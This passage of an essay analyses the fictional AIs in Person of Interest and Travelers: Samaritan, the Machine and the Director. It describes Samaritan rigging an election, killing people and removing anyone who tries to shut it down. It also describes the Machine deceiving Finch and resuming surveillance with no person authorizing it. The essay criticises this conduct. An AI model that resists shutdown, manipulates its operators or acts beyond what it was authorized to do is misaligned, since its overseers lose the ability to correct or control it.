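| Who may query it? | Nobody. The government supplies data and waits for numbers. | At first its operators, who can name any target. Later it refuses requests. |
| What does it report? | A social security number | A person's identity, location and phone, with observations, conclusions and a recommended action |
| Whom does it count as a threat? | People planning to kill | People who work against its mandates. It also tracks "deviants", who depart from social norms. |
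| May it order killings? | No, though government agents kill people on the relevant list | Yes |
| Who commands whom? | Finch sets its rules, and people decide what to do about each number | Samaritan commands Greer and Decima |

According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Samaritan's dominant mandate is to eliminate threats to national security, and its auxiliary mandate is to eliminate threats to its own survival. It interprets both loosely and also has goals of its own. Anyone who tries to switch Samaritan off counts as a threat under the auxiliary mandate, including the government that let Greer switch it on. Finch had destroyed early versions of the Machine for fighting back in this way.

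Soave writes in *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine* that Samaritan classifies everyone as either an asset or a threat to its existence. Samaritan also labels some people deviants. On screen, these include a suspected terrorist whom the police arrest during the one-day test and members of Vigilance whom Decima and the police hunt down and kill. Few viewers will object to the label in those cases, but a person can depart from social norms without committing or planning a crime, and somebody has to decide what the norms are.

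Samaritan's fuller reports do not solve the problem that Finch and Reese had with Diane Hansen's number, as Control discovers in "Control-Alt-Delete". Her agents kill three suspected terrorists, but a fourth, Yasin Said, escapes with his laptop. She asks to see what is on it, and Samaritan refuses. When she catches Said in Canada, he tells her that he won an online puzzle called Nautilus and then wrote software for an anonymous company. Samaritan runs the puzzle to find recruits. Control kills him anyway, though she has begun to doubt what she has been told.

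Control gets far more information than Shaw got from Research, but Samaritan chooses what to give her, so she can't check it any better than Shaw could. Even when a system lets its operators search for anyone, an official who depends on its answers may still be unable to see how it reached them.

### Removing the disruptive

Samaritan often gets other people to do its work without telling them what the work is. In "Nautilus", the young mathematician Claire Mahoney steals files from Silverpool, a private military company, while trying to solve Samaritan's puzzle, which she thinks is a game. Silverpool's men corner her, but snipers shoot them dead. The files then expose the company's atrocities and ruin it. Samaritan gains a recruit and gets rid of a firm that was building a rival surveillance system.

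Samaritan can kill without a human agent. In "B.S.O.D.", it uses Joseph Soriano's pacemaker to give him a fatal heart attack. It also harms people who pose no threat to it. In "M.I.A.", Root and Reese search for Shaw in a small town called Maple, which Samaritan runs as an "ant farm" for studying human nature. Residents who ask too many questions tend to lose their jobs. In the local factory, Samaritan's staff are testing brain implants on people who have done nothing wrong, including a secretary from the stock exchange.

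In the fourth-season finale, "YHWH", which aired on May 5, 2015, Samaritan begins what it calls the Correction. Control has heard the term from a captured agent who poses as a schoolteacher. Samaritan had coached the woman to talk about her children because it knew that Control had lost her mother young. Control expects a terrorist attack the next day. In a house in Washington, she finds a propane tank, signs that others are missing, and a forged memo in her name. She asks Garrison to shut Samaritan down, but he won't believe that Decima is planning an attack. She then takes a gun to NSA headquarters and waits for Greer. While confronting him, she works out that the target must be the Supreme Court, which is about to hear a case on surveillance, and sends her agent Devon Grice to clear the building and find the bomb.

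There is no bomb. Greer tells Control that the clues were a test, which she has failed, and that the Correction is a list of people Samaritan wants removed for the good of society. His men take Control away and kill Grice. Others on the list die quietly elsewhere in the country, one by lethal injection.

In New York, Fusco is transporting two arrested gang leaders, Carl Elias and Dominic Besson, when Elias's men ram the car. Dominic gets a gun, and Fusco talks him out of killing Elias. Then a sniper kills Dominic and badly wounds Elias. Both men had ordered murders, so they come closest to justifying the list. But Fusco had already arrested them, and Dominic had just listened to him. The Machine rescued Gary, the subway bomber, because it considered that somebody might change his mind, a possibility Samaritan apparently disregarded.

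Control's place on the list is harder to justify as protection. Samaritan removed her for trying to stop what she believed was a massacre, not for the torture and killing she had done for the government. An official who saw signs of a bombing and suspected the system she worked with, but did nothing, would have passed the test.

### The election in "Prophets"

Simon Lee (Jason Ritter) is a pollster for James Murray, the governor of New York, and has never called an election wrong. In "Prophets", first broadcast two weeks before the real 2014 midterm elections, he predicts that Murray will win by 52 percent to 48. Instead, Michelle Perez wins by that margin and becomes governor-elect. Murray accepts the result, but Lee goes back over the data and finds that thousands of votes seem to have disappeared, according to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Delivers One of the Most Disturbing Episodes Ever*.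 The exit polls don't match the count, and when the campaign called supporters to remind them to vote, an extraordinary number of the lines were busy.

He is right, because Samaritan has altered the vote. To deal with anyone who notices, it has picked out an unstable employee of the state elections board and arranged for him to lose his job. The man returns with a gun while Lee is meeting the official who fired him, but Shaw shoots him in the knees. If he had succeeded, the police would have had a murderer with an obvious motive, and Lee would have looked like a bystander.

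Finch assumes that Samaritan wants Perez in office. He and Root discover that she worked as an escort twenty years earlier, and they prepare to blackmail her into resigning. Before they can, she collapses at a public appearance and dies of what looks like an allergic reaction. Samaritan's assassin, Martine Rousseau, is in the room. The office passes to Perez's running mate, Nick Dawson, whom Samaritan had wanted instead. Greer visits Dawson and offers help, and Dawson then repeats Greer's phrases in a televised speech. Greer tells Rousseau that "Humanity must be carefully governed" and that Samaritan has put 58 such candidates, all without "guts or backbone", into office around the country.

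Two episodes later, Dawson's administration gives $12 million to a charity that plans to supply every student in New York with a tablet. Finch and Root believe the tablets will run Samaritan's software, so they sabotage the project. Samaritan could apparently have bought a tablet company without rigging anything, but a governor can put the devices in every school and make them look like a public service.

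Finch's blackmail would have done serious harm even if it had worked. If Perez had resigned, Dawson would presumably have taken her place, and Samaritan would have had its governor without needing to kill anyone. Perez might have lived, which matters a good deal. But Finch was about to use a secret from her past to force an apparently innocent woman out of office because of a mistaken theory, and the voters would not have got Murray back. He couldn't ask anyone outside the team to check his reasoning because the whole team was in hiding.

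### Persuading Simon Lee that he was wrong

Lee is now the only person outside the two camps who knows that somebody stole the election. The team steers him around New York without his knowledge, keeping him away from cameras. When he hides in a hotel, Finch cuts the cameras and the internet connection in his room. Lee borrows a maid's phone to call for help, and Finch cuts the line, but Lee has already said his name, which is enough for Samaritan to find him. Rousseau shoots a receptionist who is slow to answer her question, and Root is shot twice while holding Rousseau off so that Reese and Shaw can get Lee out.

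Finch destroys the evidence of fraud, then goes to the campaign office under a false name. He uses invented data to convince Lee that the forecast was wrong and that there was no conspiracy. Samaritan stops treating Lee as a threat. Lee comes to believe he had a kind of breakdown, and Gizmodo remarks that his record now has a permanent black mark.

The deception had a practical advantage over the truth. If Finch had told Lee to pretend, Lee would have had to act convinced every day while Samaritan watched him. Samaritan notices when people depart from their routines and can read signs of stress in their bodies. Lee had also spent the whole crisis trying to tell people about the fraud, and he might not have stopped.

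A later case offers weak support for the same point. When the team is protecting Sulaiman Khan, a software developer, Reese wants to tell him about both AIs and argues that Khan "is not Simon Lee", according to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Simon Lee*. Decima captures Khan soon afterward, and Greer shoots him after he asks to look Samaritan in the eyes. But Samaritan was hunting Khan before he learned anything, so ignorance might not have saved him.

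Even if Finch had no better choice, covert guardianship is supposed to exclude what he did to Lee, who wanted to expose a stolen election until Finch secretly talked him out of it. Lee will also trust his own judgment less, in a profession that depends on it. Several million voters had a right to know that their votes had been changed, but Finch destroyed the evidence to save one man and left Samaritan's governor in office.

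### What still separates the two sides

Root gives Finch her answer in the same episode: "The difference between Samaritan and the Machine is you." Gizmodo takes this to mean that the Machine owes its ethics more to its relationships than to its code, and notes that Samaritan's closest relationship is with Greer. This reading fits what Greer did when Samaritan asked him for commands. It is less reassuring when applied to Finch, who spends the episode planning blackmail and deceiving the man he is protecting.

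The A.V. Club says the difference between the two sides is that the team cares, which it considers both a weakness and a strength. Root's wounds are good evidence that the team cares about Lee, but he could not have learned this from how they treated him, because both sides watched him, interfered with his phone and wanted him to stop asking about the election. The same review argues that Samaritan's scheme is flawed because controlling 58 politicians means depending on people, who aren't dependable. Samaritan seems to have anticipated this by choosing weak-willed politicians.

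A clearer difference is that Samaritan had Perez murdered, whereas Finch wanted her to resign. Finch also stops interfering once Lee is safe, but Samaritan starts controlling Dawson with the election and has no plan to stop. People on Finch's side can also object. Reese and Shaw argued with him over McCourt, and Fusco quit and went home, while Control disappeared after objecting to Samaritan once.

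All these differences depend on Finch's restraint. Lee has no more power over Finch than over Samaritan, and doesn't know that either of them has been involved in his life. Finch already had Lee's trust, a false name and invented figures that Lee believed, and could have used them to make the pollster do as he was told.

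## The argument between the two machines and how the series ends it

Five episodes after Simon Lee's story, in "The Cold War", which CBS first broadcast on December 16, 2014, the two AIs explain to each other what gives them the right to interfere in people's lives. Lee never hears either explanation. Samaritan wants to examine its rival before destroying it. The Machine is in hiding, so Samaritan lures it out by taking over its work.

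### Two days in New York

Samaritan begins with a single number, that of Rachel Farrow, who is planning to kill her abusive husband. Reese is following her, but Jeremy Lambert, one of Greer's men, gets to her first and tells her she doesn't need to do it. Lambert has killed her husband with an insulin overdose that looks like an accident. He then turns to a street camera and tells the Machine, "Samaritan says hello."

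For a day, Samaritan does much the same for the whole city. The trains run perfectly, the police get so many leads that Fusco's precinct can barely keep up with the arrests, and crime almost disappears. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War*, Samaritan achieves this partly by executing guilty people without trial. The Machine still won't talk, so Samaritan jams the traffic, keeps Finch's team from reaching people in danger and leaks the names of people in witness protection. Lambert tells Root that Samaritan wanted to show the Machine the city under its control, and that she will now see a "less charitable" version.

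The quiet day shows that Samaritan can find and stop a great many criminals at once, and people who would have been robbed or stabbed got home safely. But the result looks better than it is, because Samaritan's own killings don't count as crimes. The death of Farrow's husband passes for an accident, so the planned murder is missing from the record even though he died. A single day also can't show whether the peace would last, since some people may only have put off their crimes.

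The violent day proves much less, because Samaritan wrecked it on purpose. A fair test would compare the quiet day with an ordinary one. The A.V. Club's review of the episode describes even the quiet day as a manipulation that might win Samaritan some followers but mainly serves to create fear. The two days do show how dangerous it would be for a city to rely on Samaritan, which can withdraw its protection overnight.

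### Samaritan's case

The Machine gives in. After a standoff in a church, Root receives the address of an elementary school, where she speaks for the Machine and a boy named Gabriel Hayward speaks for Samaritan. The accounts in Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night’s Person Of Interest* and TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap* contain most of the exchange. Put in order, Samaritan's argument runs roughly like this:

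1. People who are free to choose their beliefs kill one another over them, and have done so for thousands of years.
2. Unless something gives them structure, they will end up destroying themselves.
3. Samaritan is able to provide that structure, as it has just shown in New York.
4. Samaritan has no wish to wipe people out, because it needs the information they generate.
5. Therefore people should give up their other beliefs and follow Samaritan, which calls itself a god.

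People have long killed one another over religion and politics, but they have also set up courts, police forces and treaties to restrain one another, and they can change these when they work badly. Samaritan's argument requires that no human-made structure be good enough, but Samaritan doesn't try to show this.

Samaritan's argument also doesn't show that being able to prevent crimes entitles it to rule. Samaritan could give its forecasts to the police and leave the rest to judges and juries, or it could hand out numbers, as the Machine does. Either approach would save many of the same people without requiring anyone to obey it.

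Samaritan's need for information is not very reassuring either. Frightened people generate information just as happy people do, so Samaritan has a reason to keep people alive but not to treat them well. In the town of Maple, it studies the residents like ants, as one would expect from this kind of interest in humanity.

### The Machine's case

The Machine says less, and its argument takes more reconstruction:

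1. The world belongs to people, and so do the choices they make in it.
2. Anything with a god's power over people is hard to tell from a monster.
3. An AI with so much power needs a moral code, which the Machine has and Samaritan lacks.
4. Therefore people should govern themselves, and Samaritan has no place in their world.

Root has called the Machine a god for most of two seasons, but the Machine rejects the title. This is consistent with its remark about gods and monsters, which also applies to the Machine itself.

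Samaritan disputes the claim about the moral code. It says it learned, when it first became aware, that the Machine had tried to kill it, and that it has since seen the Machine's code waver. Finch has similar doubts. Earlier in the episode, he reminds Shaw that the supposedly benevolent Machine seemed to want Congressman McCourt dead, and warns that an AI could go on to kill large numbers of people for the good of the majority. Shaw answers that she used to kill people on the Machine's information, and that he had built it for this purpose. Neither of them can prove that the Machine will keep following its code. The Machine's better argument is about whose world it is, since that would count against even a well-behaved ruler.

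Free will raises a problem because murder is also a choice, and the Machine enlists people to stop murderers. The appeal to free will needs a limit that nobody states in the scene, something like a right to choose as long as others can go on choosing too. A killing takes away every later choice the victim would have made, so preventing one can protect more freedom than it removes. On this view, Reese may stop Rachel Farrow from killing her husband, but he may not decide whom she marries next.

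Samaritan could try to use the same reasoning. Wars end many people's choices, so a ruler who prevented every war might leave people with more freedom in total. The Machine's best reply is that free will *belongs* to people, which is a claim about who gets to decide, not about the amount of freedom in the world. If a man looks after his house badly, a more competent neighbor still isn't entitled to move in and run it. Accepting this reply means accepting that some people will die whom Samaritan would have saved.

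The Machine also accepts losses on its own side. Samaritan asks whether the Machine knows it can't win, and the Machine says yes. When Samaritan asks if it will give its life to save its human agents, the Machine replies that they share its beliefs. That is true of Root and probably of Finch, Reese and Shaw. But Fusco doesn't yet know the Machine exists, so it can't speak for him.

Neither AI persuades the other. Samaritan says "So be it" and then starts the stock market crash that leads the team into the trap in "If-Then-Else".

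### Releasing Ice-9

Near the end of the fifth season, the Machine gives out Finch's number. Reese and Shaw set out to protect him. They realize only after Root's death that he is a perpetrator as well as a victim, because he now intends to kill Samaritan. To do so, he steals a virus called Ice-9 from a military base. It will spread through the world's computers and destroy both AIs.

In TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets, Including Cut 'Reunion' Scene* (2016), Nolan calls the virus the "nuclear" option. He says it would do recoverable damage to the global economy but destroy this version of the Machine. Finch, who once refused to let his friends kill one congressman, is now prepared to act on his own judgment and harm a vast number of strangers who cannot object.

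In ".exe", first broadcast on June 14, 2016, Finch takes the virus into the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade. He has to speak the password, "Dashwood", to activate it. As sunbunny (2016) points out, this is the surname of the sisters in *Sense and Sensibility*, and Finch had hidden Grace's engagement ring in an old copy of the novel. The Machine has known the password all along and can imitate his voice, so it could release the virus without him. It leaves the choice to him, which is better evidence that it respects free will than anything it said at the school. But it tries to influence him by showing him simulations of a world in which he never built the Machine.

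### The world without the Machine

| | In the simulated world | In the series |
|---|---|---|
| Finch | Ingram is alive and Finch is uninjured, but he feels lost and has never met Grace. | Ingram dies in the ferry bombing, which also injures Finch. |
| Reese | He gets home in time to save Jessica, but she later leaves him and he kills himself. | Jessica dies, and Finch gives him a new purpose. |
| Fusco | He informs on corrupt officers to avoid prison, and his colleagues despise him. Carter is alive and has become a lieutenant. | He reforms and earns his partners' trust, but Simmons kills Carter. |
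| Shaw | She still kills for the government. Her partner, Cole, is alive, and she has never met Root. | Cole dies after questioning an order, and Shaw joins Finch's team. |
| Root | She works for Greer and Samaritan. | She joins the Machine and dies saving Finch. |

Finch first concludes that the world without the Machine is neither better nor worse, "just…different." The Machine asks whether he is sure and shows him Root's life in that world. Samaritan exists there anyway, and nothing opposes it. When Senator Garrison begins to worry about its purpose, Greer sends Root to kill him.

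The Machine has a stake in what it shows Finch, since he is judging whether he should ever have created it. It chooses the scenes and their order, and keeps the worst for the moment when he seems undecided. But it also wants him to release a virus that will kill it, so it is clearly not just trying to save itself. A copy of the Machine survives in the next episode, which makes its argument look less selfless, although it may not have been counting on that yet.

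The simulation shows one of several plausible histories. One part of it has independent support, because the officials who closed Claypool's project had just learned that the Machine worked. Without the Machine, they would have had good reason to keep Samaritan. Greer's part is harder to accept. He got Samaritan because Claypool had hidden the code in a bank and Decima stole it. With government money and another ten years, Claypool might have kept Samaritan away from Greer and taught it some of what Finch taught the Machine. He might also have failed, or the government might have misused Samaritan without Greer's help.

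The Machine's simulations may also be inaccurate. In the stock exchange, it simulated a few minutes in the lives of people it knew well and still failed to foresee that Shaw would turn up. The simulations for Finch cover about fifteen years, and nobody can ever check them against reality. The Machine usually puts a percentage on its forecasts, but it gives none here, which makes their accuracy harder to judge.

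The scenes also leave out most of the evidence. They are mainly about the team, but the best reason for building the Machine is the many strangers who would have died without it. Finch, of all people, should remember those strangers, and his first impression that the two worlds are about equally good makes sense only if he forgets them.

Even a perfect simulation of a past without the Machine would not settle Finch's decision, because he can't choose that past. He can use the virus to destroy both AIs or leave them both running. The simulation is still relevant because Samaritan is winning, and if it destroys the Machine, nothing will oppose it, as in Root's scenario. That is a reasonable argument for using the virus, though it depends more on what Samaritan has already done than on the simulation. Finch speaks the password that releases the virus.

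### The fight in the satellite

"return 0", the final episode, first aired on June 21, 2016. As the virus spreads, Samaritan pleads with Finch from the electronic billboards in Times Square. "This is the world they made," it tells him, according to TV Tropes' *Person Of Interest S 05 E 13*. Samaritan has kept a copy of itself, cut off from the internet, in a gold vault at the Federal Reserve. Finch gets inside with Reese by telling a guard that his briefcase contains a thermonuclear weapon. They infect the copy, but it starts moving to a rooftop antenna. From there it can reach a satellite, where it can wait until the virus has died out.

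The Machine plans to send a copy of itself to the same satellite to fight Samaritan. Somebody has to carry the copy to a rooftop antenna, which Samaritan has hijacked a cruise missile to destroy. Finch, who has been shot, locks Reese in the vault and goes himself. But Reese has secretly agreed with the Machine to die in Finch's place if necessary. He has switched the contents of their briefcases, and the Machine sends Finch to the wrong building. From there, Finch watches Reese on the next roof hold off Samaritan's gunmen until the upload finishes. The gunmen shoot Reese, and the missile hits the building.

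The Machine respects Reese's choice and overrides Finch's. It could hardly have respected both, since each man wanted to die so that the other could live, and Finch had already overridden Reese by locking him up. Still, the Machine protects Finch by deceiving him about where he is going, in the same episode in which it destroys Samaritan, which didn't believe in letting people choose.

In the satellite, the Machine's copy destroys Samaritan's, even though the Machine had lost trillions of simulated fights. Nolan told Fowler and Goldman (2016) that these had served as training, and that once both AIs were reduced to their essence, the Machine was bound to win. Plageman added that the virus had made the two sides more equal. TV Tropes also credits Root, who before she died wrote defenses into the Machine that it had lacked in the simulations.

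All these explanations are about fighting strength, and none affects Samaritan's argument. If Root had written weaker code, Samaritan would have won, but its claim to rule would have been just as bad. The day's events lend some support to Samaritan's argument, because one man has crippled computers around the world without asking anyone, which is the kind of thing Samaritan warned about. But they also support the case against Samaritan, that nobody should have so much power over people who can't object.

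The episode tries to give an answer in the Machine's last conversation with Finch. The Machine has watched people from birth to death and concluded that everyone dies alone, but that someone who has helped or loved another person may not entirely die. A rookie policeman jokes about a financier who has dropped dead in the street, until his partner opens the man's briefcase and finds toys for his children. This is a good answer to an AI that classifies people as assets, threats and deviants, because it shows how much those labels leave out. It doesn't show that people will stop killing one another if left alone, and Samaritan could accept all of it and still insist that somebody must keep order. The better reply is that Samaritan makes mistakes and removes the people who point them out. Control had discovered this a year earlier, but she doesn't appear in the final season, and neither AI raises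 it in the debate.

### Who asked the Machine back?

A week later, technicians have contained the virus, and Garrison is taking the blame for his part in the government's secret program. Finch has gone to find Grace. The computers come back on in the ruined subway station where the team used to hide, and the Machine's copy downloads itself from the satellite. While dying, the Machine recorded a message for it. The message begins, "If you can hear this, you're alone," and the Machine goes on to promise, "let me tell you who we were" (Fortuna, 2016, *Person Of Interest 5x13*). The copy listens and starts sorting people again. A payphone rings near Shaw, who answers it and smiles.

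It is hard to say who could have authorized the copy of the Machine to go back to watching New York. The government commissioned the Machine, but shut down the program that used it and later backed its rival. Finch, who designed and administered the Machine, has a better claim. He tried to carry the copy to the antenna himself, so he agreed that it should fight Samaritan, but not necessarily that it should resume surveillance afterward. He had also released the virus knowing that it would kill the original Machine. The public can't have agreed to anything, since, as The A.V. Club remarks of the finale, nobody outside the team will ever know how bad things could have been.

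The copy therefore gets its instructions from its predecessor. In TV Insider's *The ‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on the Series Finale’s Farewells*, Nolan compares it to an amnesiac who wakes up and finds notes about who they were and whom they will work with. A year earlier, when the team still had to rebuild the Machine from a briefcase, he wondered in TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections, The 'Terrifying Dystopia'* (2015) whether it would be the same one. Whether the copy is the same Machine following its own decision to continue or a new one following a dead AI's, no person has told it to resume.

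The creators don't treat this as a problem. Plageman told Deadline in June 2016, in remarks that TV Series Finale reprinted, that it was important for the world still to have an AI that "considers humanity," and that as far as he and Nolan knew, the Machine was now the only one. This defends the Machine's character, and five seasons of rescues support it. But the Machine no longer has a rival, an administrator or an off switch to restrain it. Plageman also told TVLine that it might have other operatives around the world. If it does, its work has grown well beyond what Finch set up in New York without any person deciding that it should.

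The strongest argument for letting the Machine continue is that people are still planning murders, and someone may die without a warning. Someone could accept that and still want a judge or an inspector to review the Machine's work occasionally, especially as Shaw has just shot Root's killer dead when he was at her mercy. Before shooting him, she admits to him that the people who taught her the value of life wouldn't want her to do it. The Machine calls her anyway. She is free to ignore the phone, but in the last shots the Machine is already scanning the pedestrians around her without their permission.

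## How the Director changes the past in Travelers

In the Director's time, everyone alive today is long dead, so it can look up their deaths in surviving records instead of predicting them as the Machine must. It uses these records to choose whose bodies the travelers will take and which events they will change.

### From a death to a mission

In the original history, Grant MacLaren dies on duty while chasing a murderer. To send a traveler into his body, the Director needs the exact time, elevation, latitude and longitude of his death, which travelers call a TELL. Smartphones record such details, and archives preserve them. In The TeleVixen's *Travelers Creator and Showrunner Brad Wright Talks Casting and Storytelling*, Wright says the idea came partly from how accurately computers can determine when an event happened. The Director also considers what a host can do. Wright told TV Show Patrol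 that MacLaren, as an FBI agent, was "perfectly placed to be very, very helpful."

Shortly before a host's recorded death, the Director overwrites the host's mind with a traveler's, and the traveler must then avoid that death. The traveler in Philip's body drops the syringe that would have killed him, and the one in Trevor's body concedes a martial arts fight. Travelers don't inherit their hosts' memories, so they make mistakes. According to MetaFilter's *Travelers: Aleksander* (2016), the new MacLaren wears the same tie three days in a row, can't log in to his computer and misses a squash game with his FBI partner.

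The Director gives most of its orders through messengers, usually children, whom it briefly makes speak for it. Adults rarely survive this, but children normally do. In the third season, however, the Director runs a program in the brain of a girl named Naomi to prevent a disaster at a nuclear plant. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 5* (2018) recounts how the program stays in her head and nearly kills her. The Director can apparently send text messages too, since Trevor gets one at the end of the first season. Texts may be easier to intercept, but they would be much safer for the children.

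The Director also can't safely send anyone to a time before the latest arrival, most likely because every traveler changes what happens afterward. If one traveler arrives on Tuesday and the Director then sends another to Monday, the second could change Monday's events so that Tuesday's host is somewhere else, or isn't dying at all. Thousands of travelers are at work around the world, and once another one arrives after a mistake, the Director can't go back to fix it.

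### The protocols

Travelers live by six numbered rules:

| Protocol | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | The mission comes first. |
| 2 | Leave the future in the past and protect your cover. |
| 3 | Don't take a life or save a life unless the Director orders it. |
| 4 | Do not reproduce. |
| 5 | When you have no orders, live your host's life. |
| 6 | Stay away from other traveler teams unless the Director orders contact. |

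In an emergency, the Director can suspend all of these by invoking Protocol Alpha.

The Game of Nerds' *Travelers S3E3 Review Protocol 3* (2019) gives a longer version of the third rule that includes "The lives of others are not your concern." This is hard to reconcile with the fifth rule, which requires travelers to live as somebody's husband or mother. Travelers often fail to follow both. As McCormack says in Peacock Alley TV's *Travelers Wears Its Canadian Heart on Its Sleeve*, "We think we're going to stick by the rules. We don't."

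He could have been thinking of his own character, whose wife, Kat, becomes pregnant in the second season. After a scan shows a possible complication, the character asks Marcy, the medic, to help Kat with medicine from the future. Marcy first tells him the pregnancy must end, but later changes her mind and decides to disguise the medicine as one of Kat's folic acid pills. Nobody asks Kat, who wants the baby and would probably have agreed to take the medicine.

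The Director makes exceptions to the third rule when they are useful to it. Mind Matters' *Travelers Portrays AI As A Benevolent God* (2019) describes how the Director cures the dying daughter of the head of the FBI and tells him, through her, that "there will come a day of reckoning." He thinks he is bargaining with God. Years later, when he is about to order an operation against MacLaren's team, the Director sends a message revealing that he made the bargain with it, and he calls off the operation. Mind Matters calls the Director benevolent, and it did save the girl, but her father could not have refused the bargain while she was dying and didn't know who was offering it.

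Philip, the team's historian, has memorized the recorded events of the period, including many deaths that he isn't allowed to prevent. He also knows the winners of horse races, which is useful for raising money until the results start to differ from what he remembers because the travelers have changed history. The Director therefore orders historians to attend **updates**, sessions that imprint the new history on their minds and strain them physically and emotionally. Protocol 2H, a secret addition to the second protocol, forbids them to tell anyone about the updates. Philip hides them from his team until the third season, although he sometimes knows what is about to happen to his friends.

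### Why teams don't know the plan

The Director tells MacLaren what to do but usually not why, whereas Finch receives a number and has to decide what to do about it. Wright explains the reason for this secrecy in Den of Geek's *Travelers*: "In the event that they were compromised, they simply don't know." McCormack similarly compared this to the Second World War in an interview with TV, eh?, saying that an agent knew only the code for his own part because knowing more would endanger his life. Critics at Large's *Unexpected Destinations* (2016) likens the team to a sleeper cell.

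The precaution is sensible because travelers can't betray a plan they have never heard. In "Room 101", someone kidnaps four of the team and interrogates them about the future. The risk of interrogation is a good reason to hide other teams' missions from them, but a weaker reason to hide the purpose of their own, since a captor who has learned the target already knows enough to interfere.

A team that doesn't know the purpose of its orders can't suggest an easier way to achieve it or notice when an order has stopped making sense, and it has trouble recognizing a false one. Later in the second season, the Faction, the travelers who reject the Director's rule, tampers with a formula that Philip has memorized and passed on as a defense against a virus. The altered formula makes the virus deadlier.

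### Deflecting Helios 685

In "Helios 685", the team joins the mission for which the Director started the program. In the original history, an asteroid hits the Atlantic 18 months later. The wave destroys much of the American east coast, and humanity never recovers from the shortages and wars that follow. Astronomers will not detect the asteroid for another two months, too late to stop it. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 6* (2016) quotes MacLaren's summary of the Director's calculation: "Prevent Helios, and we prevent the beginning of the fall."

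The travelers plan to push the asteroid off course with an antimatter-powered laser on the roof of a laboratory. Reinforcements arrive in the bodies of about 14 elderly cult members who were about to poison themselves, but an expired passport delays their bus at the border. Major Gleason, an officer who wants to make weapons from the antimatter, then attacks the laboratory with his soldiers. The Director keeps Protocol 3 in force, so a traveler with a sniper rifle can only shoot at the ground. Gleason notices this and kills most of the travelers, including Bloom, the engineer who is about to turn the key that fires the laser.

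The Director overwrites Gleason's soldiers one by one, and Gleason shoots each soldier as soon as he changes. When only Gleason is left, he tries to shoot himself rather than be taken over, but he has run out of bullets. A traveler takes over his body and turns the key, and the antimatter explodes. A rule against killing kept the travelers from shooting the soldiers, yet the Director killed several soldiers by overwriting them.

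The travelers had sworn to save the future "at peril of our own birth," because in a better history they might never be born. When MacLaren finds that he still exists, he therefore doubts that the mission worked. The laser does deflect the asteroid, which saves millions of lives, but two episodes later a newly arrived traveler reports that the future is getting worse.

The Director had correctly predicted what the laser would do to the asteroid, but not what people would do without the disaster. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 3* (2018), a recap of a later episode, suggests that the Director is good at asteroids and at predicting groups, but bad at predicting individuals. This explanation fits Gleason's attack, but it fits the future's failure to improve less well, because the collapse of a civilization depends on the behavior of very large groups.

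### Nine travelers in "17 Minutes"

The Director can sometimes correct a mistake if it acts quickly enough. In "17 Minutes", the team goes to a mountain lake to collect a meteorite as it lands. In 2068, a man named Fraser is supposed to find an element in the meteorite that makes both the Director and the transfer of minds possible. Armed divers come out of the water and kill all five team members. The Director invokes Protocol Alpha and sends a traveler into Carrie, a skydiver who is about to die in a collision with her brother, Wayne. She has 17 minutes to reach the lake.

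MetaFilter's *Travelers: 17 Minutes* (2017) lists the attempts by the travelers' numbers:

| Traveler | Host | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5001 | Carrie | She takes a friend's car, but a guard on the road shoots her. She reaches the lake moments too late. |
| 5002 | Carrie | She tries to steal a pickup truck, and the dog inside attacks her. |
| 5003 | Carrie | She gives the dog a sandwich and stabs the guard with a knife from the truck. She reaches the lake, but the team doesn't react in time. |
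| 5004–5007 | Carrie | Her body fails after so many transfers. One traveler tells her friend that the strain was too great, and the next dies in the air. |
| 5008 | Wayne | He takes a motorcycle from the truck. The guard shoots a logging trucker who is blocking the road, then shoots Wayne. |
| 5009 | The trucker | He kills the guard and helps the team fight off the divers. |

Traveler 5003 knows about the knife from GoPro footage of the previous attempt. The Director evidently receives records even of failed attempts that it then replaces with a new history. But each traveler has to arrive a little later than the last, so each has less time. A reader of Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 7* (2018) asked why nobody warned MacLaren that morning at the gas station where he and Carrie were both filling up. Once 5001 had arrived in midair, the Director could no longer send anyone back to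 the gas station.

The rescue works because the last two travelers cooperate. The trucker's traveler arrives after Wayne's, so Wayne is still running toward the lake in the new version of events. The seven travelers whom the Director sent into Carrie die to save five others and the meteorite. The Director could hardly have done otherwise if it wanted to exist, but that also makes it a poor judge of whether the sacrifice was fair. Samaritan also counted threats to its own survival among the things it had to eliminate.

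### Making a martyr in "11:27"

Congressman Ted Bishop is already a traveler by the second season. His host has an incurable heart condition, so he can't finish his long mission. He has been campaigning against Galston, an agricultural company, and a bill that would let it sell a new seed without safety tests. The seed increases harvests by 20 to 30 percent, but it depletes the soil and spreads like kudzu, a fast-growing weed. The team receives orders to assassinate Bishop during a speech and make him a martyr for the cause.

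At the same moment, 11:27 a.m., a bomb is meant to destroy the seed in Galston's laboratory and cover the sound of the shot. The bomber is Abby Paris, a young intern at the company who reported its violations but failed to stop it. Trevor and Philip befriend her, supply the bomb and drive her there. She goes in, then comes back and says that meeting them has made her want to find another way. The Director turns her into a messenger to order Trevor to take her place, and she dies as soon as she has delivered the order.

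Trevor carries the bomb inside and waits to die, but Philip disarms it remotely. Bishop starts having a heart attack during his speech, and Carly shoots him before it can kill him. Bishop accepts his death but, according to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 4* (2017), he is bitter about it and wishes he had never volunteered.

Philip defends himself to the others afterward. He argues that other companies are only weeks behind Galston, so destroying one laboratory will not keep such seeds off the market. He could erase Galston's files, and the team could plant another bomb without killing anyone they care about. MacLaren replies that they will do so if the Director orders it. Secrecy does the most damage here. Philip may have overlooked something the Director knows, but MacLaren can't say what it is, so he can only repeat that they have orders. That night, somebody else blows up the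 laboratory, which shows that the job didn't require Trevor's or Abby's death.

The orders may not have come from the Director. Metawitches later concluded that the Faction had been giving the orders during the first half of the season. That would include these, so Trevor would have been ready to die for the Faction rather than the Director. Neither the team nor MetaFilter's *Travelers: 11:27* (2017) questions where the orders came from.

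### Aleksander

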